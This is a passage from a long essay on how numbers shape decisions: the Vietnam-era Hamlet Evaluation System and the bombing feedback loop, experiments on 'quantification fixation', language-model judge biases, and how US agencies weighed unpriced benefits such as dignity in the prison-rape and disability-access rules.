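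The army soon hired an outside firm, Simulmatics, to find out whether it could trust the grades. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968), students from Saigon University interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. The researchers turned the answers into grades and compared them with the advisers'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none, the advisers' grades had a correlation of 0.35 with those based on the hamlet chiefs' accounts and 0.07 with those based on the residents'. The advisers' grades were within one letter of the residents' in 69 per cent of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 67 per cent.

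Pool and colleagues still called the system "basically sound" for following trends in the country and its districts. On security alone, the advisers' grades had a correlation of 0.53 with both the chiefs' accounts and the research team's own judgement. The figures for development were 0.30 and 0.14. The advisers' grades had almost no relation to what the residents told the students, and there are reasonable explanations for this. The residents could speak to only 16 of the 35 topics, their interviews were also an imperfect guide, and 82 per cent of the hamlets had a B or a C, which left little variation to correlate. But the weak relation still matters, because the residents were the people whose loyalty the two sides were fighting over.

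Of the 40 advisers in the study, 22 spoke no Vietnamese. Among the 11 who considered their district insecure, 7 had visited fewer than 60 per cent of its hamlets, compared with 6 of the 28 in safer districts. Advisers in insecure districts therefore tended to have less first-hand knowledge of the hamlets they graded. The researchers found no sign that advisers raised their grades as their tours went on. They thought the system could be useful as a management tool, and suggested that advisers could use it to choose priority areas for military operations.

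### From 169 questions to one score

Another 1968 study also found that the advisers' impressions did not always match conditions in the hamlets, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective system. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2017), the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin reconstructed that system from archived documents and old computer tapes.

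From July 1969, advisers and their subordinates answered 169 questions, some monthly and some quarterly. They worked with South Vietnamese officials, visited hamlets and interviewed residents. The questions covered security, politics and the economy. For example, advisers reported whether a guerrilla squad was active, who was collecting taxes, whether the village chief visited, whether children could get to a primary school, and how many households had a motor vehicle. They collected no data on hamlets under Viet Cong control, about 3 per cent of the total.

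The designers sorted most of the questions into 19 groups, called submodels, and the computer scored each group with Bayes' theorem, the rule that Finkelstein and Fairley wanted jurors to use. Suppose one question was whether guerrillas had entered the hamlet at night, and the chance of a "no" was 95 per cent in an A hamlet, 90 in a B, 70 in a C, 40 in a D and 10 in an E (these figures are invented). The computer started by giving each class a probability of 20 per cent. After a "no", it multiplied each probability by the matching chance and rescaled the results to add up to 100 per cent, which gives about 31, 30, 23, 13 and 3. It then repeated this for the next question, starting from the new probabilities.

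An A was worth 5 points, a B 4, and so on down to 1 for an E. The submodel's score was the probability-weighted average of these points, 3.72 in the example. The computer rounded it to the nearest whole number, here 4, or B. It then combined the 19 rounded scores two or three at a time until one was left. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down. Military planners received only the final whole number for each hamlet.

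Rounding could give nearly identical hamlets different grades. Suppose two hamlets both scored 4.7 on one submodel, while on another the first scored 4.49 and the second 4.50. Their plain averages would be 4.595 and 4.60. But the first hamlet's scores would be rounded to 5 and 4, which combined to make 4, and the second's to 5 and 5, which made 5, so planners would see a B for the first and an A for the second.

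The probabilities used in the calculation came from a survey of officers, who were invited to "participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". Their answers varied widely. The designers threw out any that were more than two standard deviations from the average, then averaged the rest. A question that appeared in several submodels could have different probabilities in each. Between 1970 and 1971 the designers also changed how they combined the submodels, giving less weight to economics, so a hamlet's score could change even if conditions there stayed the same.

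Those details can fairly be called arbitrary, but Dell and Querubin report that large changes in the overall score were strongly correlated with changes in security. David Donovan, who observed the data collection as an officer, wrote in his 1985 memoir that overworked advisers rushed the job or passed it on to subordinates, and that they raised their answers over time to show progress. Dell and Querubin reply that scores tended to fall in the years they studied, but advisers could still have inflated them, because conditions may have worsened faster than the scores were inflated. Daddis, whom they also cite, thought the main failing was relying too much on summary statistics and thinking too little about what they implied for policy.

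### Hamlets on either side of a line

Planners used the score to help decide where to bomb. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not a response to fresh intelligence. Corps commanders planned most of them in advance, against a quota, and considered hamlet security along with the position of friendly troops and enemy movements.

Planners sent bombers to places where the insurgency was already strong, so bombed hamlets would have had more guerrillas than other hamlets even if the bombs had made no difference. Dell and Querubin used the rounding of the scores to isolate the effect of the bombing. Hamlets just below a threshold were much like those just above it, but planners saw a worse score for them and sent more aircraft. If the two groups then diverged, the extra bombing was the likely cause.

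This comparison, called a regression discontinuity, covered about 12,200 hamlets from 1970 to 1972. In the quarter after the computer produced a score, the share of months with strikes near homes was 5.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a line than in those just above it. The average share was 28 per cent. The records combine air strikes with artillery fire, but the authors think aircraft explain most of the difference, because ground operations did not jump at the same line.

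The 1969 pilot provided a placebo check, a test in which the supposed cause is absent, because the computer calculated scores that year but nobody sent them to the planners. If hamlets below the line had some hidden feature that attracted bombs, they would have suffered more strikes in 1969 too. Instead, their figure was 1.6 points lower, with a standard error of 1.9, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and far from 5.4.

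No one could have deliberately pushed a hamlet over the line, because the unrounded scores existed only in the computer's memory and the probabilities were secret. Hamlets just above and just below the line also had similar records in the previous quarter, apart from a few differences that the researchers attributed to chance. For example, hamlets just below the line were less likely to have food other than rice for sale.

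### What the bombing did

The table gives six of the effects Dell and Querubin estimated. Each is the expected change in a hamlet that goes from no strikes to the average over the rest of the war, which was strikes in 26 per cent of months. The standard errors are theirs multiplied by 0.26.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of average bombing (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 | 11 |
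| Viet Cong political branch active | 25% | +25 | 10 |
| Viet Cong attack in a given month | 16% | +9 | 5 |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 | 12 |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 | 8 |
| Participation in civic organisations | 29% | −13 | 7 |

The bombing had the opposite of its intended effect. After the strikes there were more guerrillas, and the government had trouble collecting taxes and filling seats on village committees. Westmoreland had expected firepower to reduce the enemy's forces and destroy his morale, and Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, had wanted to convince peasants that the government was "the wave of the future". Dell and Querubin also found no sign of movement to the cities on the scale suggested by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who had argued that bombing would drive people there and bring them under government control.

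These estimates are imprecise. The range for the guerrilla squads, two standard errors either way, runs from about 5 points to 49, and the ranges for attacks and civic participation include zero. The estimates are also extrapolations. They describe a 26-point increase in bombing, but being just below a line raised a hamlet's bombing over the rest of the war by only 4.4 points, so they in effect multiply the observed differences by about six. That is right only if each further increase in bombing has the same effect as the first. The estimates also apply only to hamlets where the score changed the decision to bomb. Planners with detailed intelligence on a target would have bombed it whatever its score, and those strikes may have worked better.

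The guerrilla squads are still good evidence that bombing created new insurgents, because their members came from the village. If bombing had only drawn in fighters from elsewhere, the effect would have appeared mainly in the roving units. According to separate military records, American troops attacked more often near bombed hamlets as the war went on, and Vietnamese interviewers recorded more complaints about security there. Both sources are separate from the reports of advisers, who might have exaggerated the guerrilla threat in bombed hamlets to justify the strikes.

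The most likely reason is anger. Half the bombs from an F-105, a common fighter-bomber, landed more than 447 feet from their target, so a bomb aimed at guerrillas could easily hit a farmhouse. In interviews with 2,400 prisoners and defectors, the RAND Corporation found that volunteers for the Viet Cong were more likely than conscripts to have grievances against the government, such as the killing of relatives. Poverty was another motive, though the bombing's effects on the local economy were weaker and slower to appear.

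Bombardment may not always backfire. Dell and Querubin cite Jason Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya, where Russian gunners, often drunk, fired at random intervals. The villages they shelled had far fewer insurgent attacks afterwards.

### The loop

The bombing also affected the score. When strikes brought more guerrillas to a hamlet, the adviser reported them and the next quarter's score fell, which gave the planners a stronger reason to bomb again.

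The figures show this happening. Two hamlets with almost the same score in one quarter should be equally likely to end up above the line in the next. If the first rounding had mattered for only one quarter, the gap of 5.4 points would have averaged about 0.7 over eight quarters. Instead it averaged 4.4 points until the Americans left. Some of this may be because planners kept using old target lists, but security had already deteriorated within one quarter of the first strikes.

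The mistake was treating a low score as a reason to bomb. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, so its score would fall further even if the adviser answered all 169 questions honestly. Goodhart's law does not describe this loop well, because nobody had to cheat.

### The army and the marines

Dell and Querubin also compared two ways of fighting the war. Marines commanded the northernmost of South Vietnam's four military regions, and the army commanded the one next to it. The marines put small units into villages to work with local militias, built schools and offered medical care. The army relied on search and destroy operations and heavy fire. Ewell, who ran Speedy Express, later wrote that "the only way to overcome VC control is by brute force". The first version of the Hamlet Evaluation System was modelled on a scoring table that the marines used to track their work in villages.

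The study compared 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary, for the period up to the marines' departure in April 1971. On the marines' side, the Viet Cong were 56 percentage points less likely to have an armed presence and 48 percentage points less likely to attack the hamlet. Schools and health care were also better there. But there was no clear difference in the activity of the Viet Cong's political branch, and the gap in the overall measure of security was too small to distinguish from chance.

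They also used surveys in which Vietnamese interviewers asked people their opinions. Respondents in the marines' region were 16 points more likely to like Americans and 38 points more likely to think the American presence beneficial. Only 13 of the surveyed hamlets lay within 25 kilometres of the boundary, so they widened the band to 100 kilometres, where other things could differ too. Respondents may also have said what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear.

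This evidence is weaker than the bombing results, because there was only one boundary and the army and marines differed in more than their tactics. Marine officers could spend a whole year in combat posts, while army officers spent six months. The marines' side had more roads in 1929, and probably more military posts. But pre-war attacks, terrain and recruits' test scores were similar. When the army took over some districts from the marines in 1967, refugees began to appear five times as fast, according to the military historian Austin Long, which also supports the result. The comparison still can't separate the effect of the schools from that of the patrols, or show that either approach was better than staying out of the war.

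### The score and the villagers

The Americans used the hamlet scores to help decide which hamlets to bomb. Since commanders worked to a quota, the scores probably affected where bombs fell more than how many were dropped. In the hamlets bombed because of their scores, life got worse and it became easier to recruit guerrillas. Schools and clinics also counted slightly towards the score, so in principle the closure of a clinic could lower a hamlet's score enough to make it more likely to be bombed.

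The arbitrary probabilities were a fault, and they fit Yankelovich's second step, but correcting them would have helped little. Even with perfect scores, planners would still have sent aircraft to the least secure hamlets. They knew roughly how secure each hamlet was, but they also needed to know how a strike would change that. They assumed the answer, much as Westmoreland assumed that enough deaths would break Hanoi's will.

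American officials could have learned about the effects of bombing from the Hamlet Evaluation System. Its monthly form had an entry for strikes near people's homes, alongside the entries for guerrillas, taxes and schools. Even a simple comparison of more and less heavily bombed hamlets gives results close to Dell and Querubin's, though at the time nobody could have been sure that the bombs were the cause. Regression discontinuity, a method that two American psychologists, Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell, had published in 1960, would have helped with that. Komer, who had gone on to run the pacification programme, wrote in 1970 that the full use of the system's data might have to be left to academics.

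Working out which hamlets had been close to a line between grades took almost half a century and some luck. The tapes survived because of a subpoena in a lawsuit involving IBM. The work also required the tables of probabilities, which were among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington.

The later analysis also omits the number of villagers killed or injured from its table, which covers outcomes American officials cared about, such as guerrillas, taxes and civic organisations. Dell and Querubin say they have no systematic data on how the people who were bombed viewed the bombing.

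## Experiments on choices between numbers and words

The planners who used the hamlet scores never saw the same hamlets described in words, so nobody can say how much the numbers swayed them. An experiment can measure the effect of numbers by giving everyone the same facts and changing only which ones appear as figures. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) did this in *Does counting change what counts?*, which reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people. They preregistered every experiment, filing their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data. People tended to favour the option that was better on whichever attribute appeared as a number, which the researchers call quantification fixation.

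### Two hotels

In one experiment, 1,000 people imagined booking a holiday with a partner before a discount expired that night. They chose between Hotel Milton, which cost $100 a night and had 3 stars, and Hotel Luxe, which cost $400 and had 5. Half of the participants saw the prices in dollars and the ratings as rows of filled-in stars. The other half saw the ratings as figures, 3.0 and 5.0, and the prices as rows of filled-in cash symbols. Everyone knew that prices on the website ran from $100 to $500, so they could assume that four symbols out of five meant $400.

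When the ratings were numeric, 51.6 per cent chose Hotel Luxe. When the prices were numeric, 33.0 per cent did.

The experiment doesn't depend on whether two more stars are worth $300 a night, which nobody can say. Participants were randomly assigned to the two versions, so the groups should have had similar tastes and budgets. If the format had no effect, about the same share of each group should have chosen Luxe. The gap of 18.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 12 to 25) is therefore an estimate of the format's effect.

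The pictures left some room for doubt because, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, the step from $100 to $400 may look bigger than the step from one cash symbol to four. They then tried other formats. In a choice between two interns, grades in one course were letters and grades in the other were percentage ranges. The candidate with the better management grade was chosen 83.8 per cent of the time when management grades were percentages and 68.9 per cent when calculus grades were. In a choice between conference sites, an on-screen key translated each word into a score from 1 to 5, with "excellent" meaning 5. Even so, 78.0 per cent picked the better-connected site when connectedness was given as a number, and 60.8 per cent when sustainability was.

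In both of those cases the same option was more popular either way, only by a different margin. With used cars, the more popular option changed. When the score for a car's condition was numeric, 62.8 per cent chose the car in better condition over the safer one, but only 23.6 per cent did when the safety score was numeric.

The *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”* describe a version in which each participant saw a single hotel and decided whether to book it. A numeric rating raised bookings at Hotel Luxe from 40.2 to 72.4 per cent. Bookings at the cheap Hotel Milton did not clearly differ, at 45.4 per cent with a numeric price and 49.6 per cent with a numeric rating, although by the same logic the numeric price should have raised them.

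### A promotion with two baselines

The hotel experiment can't show which group's choices the format distorted, because both groups saw one numeric attribute. To find out, Chang and colleagues asked 2,000 people to choose which of two software engineers to promote. Engineer A was 95 per cent likely to advance through the ranks and 70 per cent likely to stay with the company. For Engineer B, the figures were 80 and 90 per cent. Where words replaced the figures, participants could see what the words meant, for example that "almost certain" meant 95 per cent. Two of the four groups saw both attributes in the same format.

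| How the attributes appeared | Share choosing engineer A |
|---|---|
| Advancement as a number, retention in words | 44.2% |
| Both in words | 32.7% |
| Both as numbers | 27.9% |
| Retention as a number, advancement in words | 21.8% |

The difference between the two groups in the middle rows could easily be due to chance. Compared with both groups, mixing the formats moved choices up when advancement was given as a number and down when retention was.

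A company could therefore avoid this distortion by putting figures on both attributes or on neither. The view that more measurement cures the McNamara fallacy is right in this case, but describing both attributes in words worked about as well. Words have an advantage when nobody has a reliable figure for one of the attributes, because inventing one would repeat the second of Yankelovich's four steps.

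### Choices with money at stake

Participants' answers in those experiments had no consequences, but in the next one they affected pay. Workers on the online platform Prolific had already played three ten-question games for pay. New participants picked one of two workers as an "employee" and earned 5 cents for every trivia question that worker had answered correctly. They couldn't see the trivia scores, but they saw the workers' scores for a "Math Game", which involved rotating shapes in the mind, and for a game about judging angles. One game's scores appeared as numbers and the other's as partly filled bars. Participants chose the worker with the higher maths score 66.5 per cent of the time when the maths scores were numbers and 54.5 per cent of the time when the angles scores were numbers.

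Maths scores predicted trivia performance better than angles scores did. People who saw the angles scores as numbers earned 26 cents on average, and those who saw the maths scores as numbers earned 28. So quantification fixation lowers earnings when the less useful attribute is given as a number, and may even raise them when the more useful one is.

In an experiment on donations, Chang and colleagues recruited 701 people in person at two university laboratories and a Chicago storefront. Each chose which of two environmental charities would receive a dollar. The Natural Resources Defense Council scored higher for accountability and finance (96 per cent against 85), while the Nature Conservancy scored higher for culture and community (93 against 88). When the finance scores were shown as numbers, 56.7 per cent chose the Council, compared with 41.4 per cent when the culture scores were shown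 as numbers. In a sample of 602 adults chosen to resemble the US population, the gap was about twice as large, at 56.0 per cent against 25.9.

Chang and colleagues also tested this outside the laboratory, with an advertisement on Facebook and Instagram that invited people to vote on which of the two charities should get $1,000. The voters didn't know they were in an experiment. The researchers had hoped for 1,000 voters but got 236, and another 92 people left before finishing. The percentages were 48.3 and 35.6, a gap about the same size as in the laboratory, but the preregistered test gave a p-value of 0.065, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

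### Why figures weigh more

There were reasons to expect the opposite result. Many people find numbers hard to use, and one victim's story moves donors more than statistics about thousands do. In the studies Kaye and Koehler reviewed, mock jurors also gave statistical evidence too little weight.

Chang and colleagues propose that the cause is "comparison fluency", meaning that numbers are easier to compare than words. People can see that 96 is 11 more than 85, but they can't subtract "moderate" from "excellent" without turning both into numbers. Comparison fluency may also explain why jurors behave differently, since a juror has only one palm print to consider and has to combine its figure with a hunch about guilt.

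If ease of comparison is the cause, awkward numbers should carry less weight. Chang and colleagues asked 2,000 people to vote on which of two parks a city should build. One park scored 75 out of 100 for community benefit and 25 for efficiency, and the other had the reverse. Participants saw one attribute as a number and the other as a bar. Half of them saw the numbers as 75/100 and 25/100, and the other half saw the equivalent fractions 51/68 and 23/92.

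| | Chose the higher-benefit park when benefit was a figure | Chose it when efficiency was a figure | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy figures | 84.1% | 75.0% | +9.1 |
| Awkward figures | 72.7% | 78.4% | −5.7 |

With awkward figures the gap points slightly the other way, though Chang and colleagues describe this as a weaker effect. The reversed gap is only about twice its standard error, so it may be due to chance. When they repeated the experiment with different scores, such as 63/70 in place of 90/100, the awkward figures cut the gap from 33.8 points to 24.8. Awkward figures reduced the effect of the numbers in both experiments, but most of it remained in the repeat.

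The effect should also be stronger in people who are comfortable with numbers, and it was. The 602 adults in the charity experiment rated their own comfort with numbers on a six-point scale, with questions such as how good they were at working out a 15 per cent tip. For a person of average comfort, the format shifted the choice by about 30 points, and each further point on the scale added about 10. The participants also took a four-question test of actual skill. Each correct answer added about 5 points to the effect, with a standard error of 4, so the true difference could be zero. The experiment gives no evidence that skill with numbers reduces the effect.

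The weakest evidence that ease of use explains the effect comes from two experiments in which participants rated how easy, comfortable and confident they had felt using each piece of information. Adjusting for these ratings shrank the effect from 29.5 points to 25.6 in one experiment and from 35.4 to 29.0 in the other, so felt ease accounts for roughly 13 to 18 per cent of it. Even that may be an overestimate, because people gave the ratings after choosing and may describe whatever they relied on as easy to use. Chang and colleagues say the effect probably has several causes.

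### Whether a number signals importance

Participants could have taken the number as a hint about what matters, like the bicycle buyer at Yankelovich's third step. Preferring the numeric attribute would then be sensible.

Chang and colleagues tested whether figures signal importance by asking people to choose between a cheap restaurant further away and an expensive one nearby. When the cost of a meal was given as a number, 85.4 per cent chose the cheap one, compared with 59.4 per cent when the travel time was. A different group of 500 people saw only a blank template. Some saw "$XX" for cost and a row of empty footprints for distance, and the others saw "XX minutes" and a row of empty cash symbols. They then picked the attribute that mattered more. Of those who expected cost as a figure, 72.4 per cent chose cost, compared with 76.4 per cent of those who expected it as symbols. If figures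 signalled importance, the first share should have been higher.

The test's margin of error allows a difference of up to about 10 points in stated importance, and people may judge importance differently when filling in an empty form than when choosing between two restaurants. But a 10-point shift would still be much smaller than the 26-point shift in choices. Most people seem to have given the pictured attribute less weight without deciding that it mattered less. That resembles the omission in Yankelovich's second step more than the belief in his third.

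Several other explanations did badly too:

- **Memory.** People recalled numeric attributes only slightly better, 93.3 per cent of the time against 91.7, and the difference in recall did not predict their choices.
- **Precision.** The effect was just as large when the price was a vague range, such as $25 to $45, as when it was exactly $35.
- **Misjudged gaps.** When Chang and colleagues asked whether the difference between two figures matched the difference between two bars, 77.6 per cent correctly said that it did. Being asked did not reduce the effect.
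- **Haste.** Making people wait ten seconds before choosing still left a gap of 27.6 points.

### How far the results reach

A third of the participants still paid $300 more for the better hotel when its rating was only a row of stars. The word "fixation", which suggests that people see only the numbers, therefore overstates the effect. Knowledge at Wharton's *How numbers drive behavioral decision making* overstates it further by saying that numeric attributes "crowded out" the others. Nobody in the experiments treated the stars as meaningless or denied that hotels differ in quality, as the fourth step would require.

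The attribute without a number was also always on the screen next to the other one, in a form that people could convert into a number. Ewell's reports on the Mekong Delta had no entry for the farmers' goodwill. People probably give less weight to an attribute that is missing from the page than to one described there in words, but these experiments never removed an attribute, so they can't show how much less. The attributes also already had scores, which the experiments replaced with a word or a bar. None was like the late father's bicycle, for which it is unclear that any score exists.

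Most participants spent about two minutes on the task and earned around 32 cents. They decided alone, had no expertise in hiring or city budgets, and did not have to defend their choices. A committee that argues for a week over a hospital might correct the tendency to favor numbers, or its members might find figures easier to use in an argument. Chang and colleagues suggest that numbers could lose their advantage where people find them distasteful, as in moral trade-offs or the choice of a romantic partner. They haven't tested this, or whether wording that is easier to compare would reduce the effect.

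No other team appears to have published a replication, critique or follow-up experiment in 2025 or 2026. The 21 experiments used separate groups of people, and the data and materials are public, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance in one sample. But the same four researchers designed all the experiments, and only the vote by 236 people tested people who didn't know they were in an experiment.

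### Language models as judges and shoppers

Language models can also be the judges, such as when they score another model's answers or choose a product for a customer. No published study seems to have given a model the same trade-off twice with the numbers moved from one attribute to the other, so nobody knows whether models show quantification fixation, though some related biases are better documented.

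*OffsetBias* (2024) describes a "concreteness bias", in which model judges find an answer more credible when it contains specific details such as numerical values, technical terms or citations. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, include it among 12 biases in a benchmark for 18 model judges. This bias alone would not produce quantification fixation. Each hotel has one figure and one row of symbols, so a judge that merely rewarded figures would have no reason to prefer either.

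Models that shop on someone's behalf respond strongly to prices and ratings. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), changes in price, rating, product order or a nudge shifted the models' choices, sometimes by 90 points or more, and people's choices by 4 to 10 points. The experiment compared high values with low ones, so it doesn't show whether models give more weight to figures than to words.

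Presentation also affects models' choices. *PriceBench* (2026) changed the layout and instructions for six models that book on a customer's behalf. Asking the small model Phi-4 Mini to reason in writing before answering cut the premium it would pay for better reviews from $1,020 to $147. No model switched from favouring better reviews to favouring worse ones. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose differently depending on whether the same outcomes were worded as gains or losses. Letting them read more about the options narrowed the gap in most models, but rarely to within the study's 10-point threshold.

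The explanation for the human effect may not carry over to language models. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked models which of two things ranked higher on a numerical attribute. The models often based their answers on how well known each thing was, or which came first in the question, even when they could have compared the figures they had learned. Larger models used their figures more when those figures were reliable. The figures came from training, though, and models may handle two numbers given in the prompt differently.

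The promotion experiment would be easy to run on a model because it needs only the four versions in the table above and many repetitions. The order of the engineers would have to vary between runs, because which product came first strongly influenced at least two of the shopping models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano.

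## Human dignity and other unquantified benefits in US regulation

US federal agencies can often estimate in dollars what a regulation will cost, but some of its benefits, such as sparing people humiliation, have no agreed price.

### The instructions to agencies

Under Executive Order 12866, which Bill Clinton signed in 1993, agencies must show that the benefits of an important rule justify its costs. Clinton told them to include benefits that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider". In January 2011 Barack Obama added, in Executive Order 13563, that agencies "may consider (and discuss qualitatively)" values such as equity, human dignity and fairness. The word "may" makes this optional.

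Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews agencies' rules, covers how to handle benefits that are hard to quantify. An agency that can't express a benefit in dollars should give whatever figures it has in other units and describe the rest. It should also list the unquantified effects in a table and mark the most important. If these effects could affect the decision, the circular recommends break-even analysis, which means working out how large an unquantified benefit would have to be to justify a known cost.

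The budget office issued Circular A-4 in September 2003 and replaced it in November 2023. In January 2025, Donald Trump ordered the budget director to revoke the newer version and reinstate the older one (The White House, 2025), so the 2003 text applies in 2026. Both versions tell agencies to describe effects they can't price. The "ten-for-one rule" in the same executive order matters more for unquantified benefits. An agency must find ten old regulations to repeal for each new one it wants, and for 2025 the total cost of new rules, net of repeals, had to be below zero. Only costs count toward that limit, so a benefit has no effect on it whether or not anyone has priced it.

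Federal agencies often don't put a dollar value on a rule's benefits or costs. They issued 47 major rules in fiscal year 2012, according to the budget office's report to Congress, and 22 of these mainly moved money through the federal budget. Agencies put a dollar value on both costs and benefits for 14 of the other 25. Even those 14 estimates may be incomplete, because a rule counts toward the total even if the agency valued only some of its benefits.

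### The standards against prison rape

The Prison Rape Elimination Act of 2003 required the Attorney General to adopt national standards for preventing and responding to sexual abuse in custody. The Department of Justice's *National Standards To Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Prison Rape* (2012) cover staffing, training, inmate screening, and ways to report abuse. The department estimated that full compliance would cost $468.5 million a year. It expected actual spending to be lower, because states that refuse to comply risk losing only 5 per cent of certain federal grants.

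The Department of Justice's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) estimated that more than 209,400 people were victims of sexual abuse in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities in 2008. It calculated the monetary value of avoiding each kind of abuse in two ways. One used studies of what society would pay to reduce such crimes. The other, which the department preferred, drew on jury awards for pain and suffering to estimate what a victim would accept as compensation. For an adult, avoiding the most serious category was valued at $310,000 by the first method and $480,000 by the second. Avoiding the least serious, touching by staff, was valued at $600.

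The department then had to estimate how much abuse the standards would prevent, and it had no good basis for a forecast. It asked instead how much they would *need* to prevent. For adult prisons, the calculation takes three steps:

1. The cost of all sexual abuse in prisons was $20,637 million a year, spread over 89,700 victims. The average is about $230,000 per victim.
2. Full compliance in prisons would cost $64.9 million a year.
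3. Dividing $64.9 million by $230,000 gives 282. If the standards spare 282 people a year, their priced benefits equal their cost.

The table repeats this for every kind of facility. The average values come from dividing the department's totals.

| Facilities | Cost per year | Average value of one fewer victim | Victims to prevent per year | Share of all victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisons | $64.9m | $230,000 | 282 | 0.3% |
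| Jails | $163.4m | $238,000 | 686 | 0.6% |
| Juvenile facilities | $131.9m | $496,000 | 266 | 2.5% |
| Police and court lockups | $95.5m | $248,000 | 385 | unknown |
| Community confinement | $12.8m | $248,000 | 52 | unknown |
| All | $468.5m | $280,000 | 1,671 | under 1% |

The department thought it reasonable to expect at least this much. Its other methods for estimating the number of victims and the value of sparing them gave totals between 1,667 and 2,329, which are still small.

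The calculation assumes that the standards would prevent serious and minor abuse in the same proportions as they occur. If they stopped only the most serious category in prisons, 135 fewer victims a year would be enough. If they stopped only touching by staff, they would have to protect about 108,000 people, which is more than the total number of prison victims.

### How dignity entered the prison analysis

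The department quoted Obama's order and wrote that sexual violence offends human dignity. In the impact assessment, it said that the constitutional rights of prisoners express the country's commitment to dignity and equality, and that among the qualitative benefits these values "stand paramount". It also listed benefits it had not priced. Victims would lose less dignity and privacy while investigators collected evidence, other inmates would be less afraid, and families would worry less.

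Some of these benefits could have been quantified. One state agency suggested estimating the savings from lower staff turnover. The department calculated in a footnote that if turnover fell from 16.2 to 16.0 per cent in a workforce of 445,000, and each new recruit cost $5,000, prisons would save about $4.5 million a year. It didn't know how much turnover would fall, so it left the saving out of the total.

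Dignity had no effect on the result. The department noted that if it could have counted dignity, equity and fairness, the break-even number would have been lower than 1,671, "perhaps significantly lower". But it had already concluded that the standards would reach 1,671, so the priced benefits were enough to justify the decision without dignity.

Dignity would have mattered if the standards had been less effective. Suppose they spared only 1,000 people a year, spread over the facilities as in the table. The priced benefits would be about $280 million, $188 million less than the costs, so someone would have had to decide whether dignity and the other unpriced benefits were worth about $188,000 for each person spared. The $280,000 in priced benefits per person may already include some of the value of dignity, since jury awards for pain and suffering probably reflect humiliation as well as injury.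 Adding a separate sum for dignity could count the humiliation twice.

The department also saw that the number of abuse reports would be a poor measure of success, because an increase may mean either more abuse or more trust among inmates that reporting works. It therefore wrote most of the standards as required procedures, checked by outside auditors every three years, and set no targets for the number of incidents. It avoided the mistake the US Army made in Vietnam when it judged officers by the body counts they reported. But this made it hard to check later whether the standards had spared 1,671 people a year from abuse.

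The Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours stronger regulation, objected to the 168-page analysis as "labored, distasteful, and gratuitous". Congress had only forbidden standards that would impose "substantial additional costs", and full compliance would cost 0.6 per cent of what American prisons and jails spent each year. The centre was right that the statute did not require the calculation, but the executive orders did. The prices also showed how little the standards had to achieve to be worth their cost, which a legal test of affordability could not have shown.

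### Five cents a visit

The disability access rules of 2010 are a better test, because the priced benefits of two requirements were smaller than their costs. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires new and altered buildings to be accessible, and the 2010 rules updated the building standards. The Department of Justice analysed nearly 120 changes across more than 65 types of facility. It priced only the benefits that disabled people would get from using a building, such as spending less time reaching a seat, and discussed embarrassment and segregation in words. The priced benefits of the rules as a whole exceeded their costs by $9.3 billion, with future amounts discounted at 7 per cent a year.

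Two of the most expensive requirements concerned the space beside the toilet in single-user toilet rooms. The Department of Justice's *Additional benefits of water closet clearance standards* (2010) explains that wheelchair users learn to move onto a toilet from the side because this is the safest method and the one that most often lets them manage alone. Without that space, many need another person's help to use the toilet and lose their privacy.

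For rooms whose doors open outwards, the cost exceeded the priced benefits by $454 million over the life of the rules, or about $32.6 million a year. The department estimated that disabled people would use the newly accessible rooms 677 million times a year, so the shortfall was just under 5 cents per visit. The requirement is justified if safety, independence, and freedom from stigma and humiliation are worth at least that much per visit. The department thought they were worth far more.

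Rooms whose doors open inwards cost more to alter because the door takes up floor space, and altering them would benefit fewer people. Costs exceeded the quantified benefits by $19.14 million a year, or $2.20 for each of 8.7 million visits. The department was less emphatic here, saying that this figure "approximates, and probably understates" what wheelchair users would pay.

Both calculations have the same form. If *C* is the yearly cost, *B* the priced benefits and *n* the number of uses, the unpriced benefit must be worth at least

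(*C* − *B*) / *n*

per use. In the prison analysis, the department knew the value per victim and solved for the number of victims. In the disability rules, it had an estimate of the number of visits and solved for the value. Only the second kind of calculation tests what dignity is worth.

The department adopted both requirements even though together they cost $720 million more than their priced benefits, so the unpriced benefits decided the outcome. This counts against the claim that officials always ignore what they can't measure. However, the law made that decision easier, because the Americans with Disabilities Act is a civil rights statute whose purpose is equal access.

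The 5-cent conclusion is robust. Even if the department had overestimated visits tenfold, the threshold would be about 48 cents. The $2.20 conclusion is weaker, because halving the visits would raise the threshold to $4.40, and the department supported its judgement with its own experience. Asking wheelchair users would have provided useful evidence for the inward-opening doors, though hardly any answer could have changed the decision on the others.

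### Whether a listed benefit counts for anything

Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, argued in *Priceless* (2004) that analysts who list unquantified benefits and then compare dollar totals in practice value those benefits at zero. Costs are usually easier to price than benefits, since an engineer can estimate the cost of a filter but an unharmed childhood has no market price. On their account, this biases the comparison against regulation even when every analyst is honest. Tribe made a similar complaint about trials when he wrote of "the dwarfing of soft variables".

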